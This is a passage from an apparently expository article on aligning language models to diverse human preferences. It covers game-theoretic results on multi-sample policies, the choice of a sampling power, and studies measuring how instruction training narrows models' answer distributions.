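The proof uses a game with $k+1$ players. Each player submits one response, and a player's payoff is the probability that a user strictly prefers that response to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy. By the second condition, each player wins with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. No player can gain by switching policies at an equilibrium, so no rival policy can beat $k$ samples from the shared policy with probability greater than $1/(k+1)$.

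Cai and Zheng also show that drawing more samples from a Nash solution may not help. If 51% of users like A best and 49% like B best, a policy that always gives A loses to B 49% of the time, however many copies of A the user sees.

The theorem supports variety, but not the Bradley-Terry policy in particular. For the population with fixed tastes for short and long answers, the two-sample equilibrium gives short answers 60% of the time and long answers 40%, whereas matching would give 70% and 30%. If all users instead assign the same strengths to responses and judge every copy of a response afresh, as in a single Plackett-Luce model, a stronger response always improves a player's chances, so the equilibrium is the greedy policy for every $k$. Whether several samples should differ therefore depends on whether people have lasting differences in taste or each person's judgments vary from one time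 to the next. Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal which is true, because both cases can produce the same pairwise frequencies.

A policy designed for many samples can also do badly with few. Under a further condition, which both kinds of population satisfy, Cai and Zheng prove that a policy designed for $k$ samples guarantees a rate of $\min(k, \ell)/(k+1)$ when the user sees $\ell$ of them. For a policy designed for nine samples, the guarantee falls to 10% if the user sees only one. They have not yet tested the method on language models. They acknowledge that users may not want to read many responses, and that software choosing for them may choose wrongly.

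### Choosing the power

Comparisons cannot determine the power $t$, just as they cannot determine $\gamma$, because they show how people judge responses and not how often a model should give them. Anyone who knows that a policy uses $t = 2$ can recover the raters' odds by taking the square roots of the policy's odds. Fitting a policy directly to comparisons gives $t = 1$ only because the developer chose to treat the policy's log-probabilities as rewards.

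The power has to come from what the policy is for. For the population in which 70% of users want short answers and 30% want long ones, different goals lead to different policies:

| Goal | Short and long answers | Power $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the most users with one sample | 100%, 0% | Greedy limit |
| Satisfy the most users with two samples | 70%, 30% | 1 |
| Satisfy the most users with three samples | 60%, 40% | 1/2 |
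| Give the worse-served group the best chance | 50%, 50% | 0 |
| Maximise the average logarithm of a user's chance, with one sample | 70%, 30% | 1 |

To derive the second and third rows, let $p$ be the probability of a short answer. With $k$ samples, the share of satisfied users is

$$0.7\,\bigl[1 - (1-p)^k\bigr] + 0.3\,\bigl[1 - p^k\bigr]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives odds of $(0.7/0.3)^{1/(k-1)}$ for a short answer. Matching is therefore exactly optimal for two samples ($k=2$), but this result depends on there being only two responses. If 60% of users have A as their favourite, 30% have B and 10% have C, the policy that satisfies the most users with two samples gives A two thirds of the time, B one third and C never.

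The goal in the last row of the table supports matching for any number of responses, because the best policy under it gives each response as often as users have it as their favourite. The logarithm falls without limit as a group's chance of getting its favourite approaches zero, so the goal rules out ignoring any group, though it still gives larger groups more weight. Someone who accepts this goal has a reason to match favourites, and to use the Bradley-Terry policy if favourites are proportional to strengths. Raters' choices do not show that the goal is the right one.

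### How closely models reproduce human preferences

Whatever the right target is, current training tends to narrow the range of a model's answers. In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions, before and after alignment training, with the answers of people in several countries. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are equal. For the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 and people in the United States, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and it changed similarly in most other comparisons.

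Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, repeated the test with newer models and seven datasets, which included opinion surveys, book preferences and random draws from an urn. Training models to follow instructions moved them further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons. The researchers also took the original models, from before the instruction training, and trained them instead on a large collection of tasks with varied answers, such as different people's opinions and repeated draws from a distribution. The collection did not include the seven test datasets. On those datasets, the resulting models came closer to the target distribution than the original models in 10 of 21 comparisons, did about equally well in 10 and did worse in one. For a survey of opinions around the world, the Jensen-Shannon divergences (the squares of the corresponding distances)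 were:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training | After training on varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

The models trained on varied answers were generally worse than the instruction-trained ones at tasks with a single correct answer. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because instruction training combines several methods.

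Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected responses that expressed contrasting values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, or economic security against self-expression. When 21 language models answered the same prompts freely, nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, and the range of these answers covered only 41% of people's preference scores. Part of this gap may come from the study's design, since people chose from responses selected to be diverse, while the models wrote their own.

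This narrowness also limits what developers can learn from comparisons, because raters can only judge the responses they see. When a model generated four responses independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values together raised this to 60%. A preference dataset with no traditional responses provides no direct evidence of their strength for training a matching policy.

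Developers can also train models directly on population shares, without comparisons. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the shares of Americans who gave each answer to survey questions. Jo measured error with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move along the scale of answers to turn one distribution into the other. On questions left out of training, the error fell from 0.22 for the original model to 0.13. Choosing the best single temperature for the original model reduced it only to 0.17. Open-ended answers were harder to match. On questions from the game show *Family Feud*, the average total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.07 to 0.67. Training on those questions also reduced the model's creative ability.

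A model can also fail to sample from a distribution that it can describe correctly. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to simulate tossing a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. The model could usually describe such distributions correctly, but it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Larger untrained models were no better across a range of distributions, and the best change to prompting or sampling removed only 19% of the error.

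The researchers then trained the small model with a reward that compared how often each outcome appeared in a group of samples with how often it should. This reduced the probability of heads to 4.1%, still eight times too high. With an error of that size, a harmful response that should appear 5,000 times in a million would appear 41,000 times.
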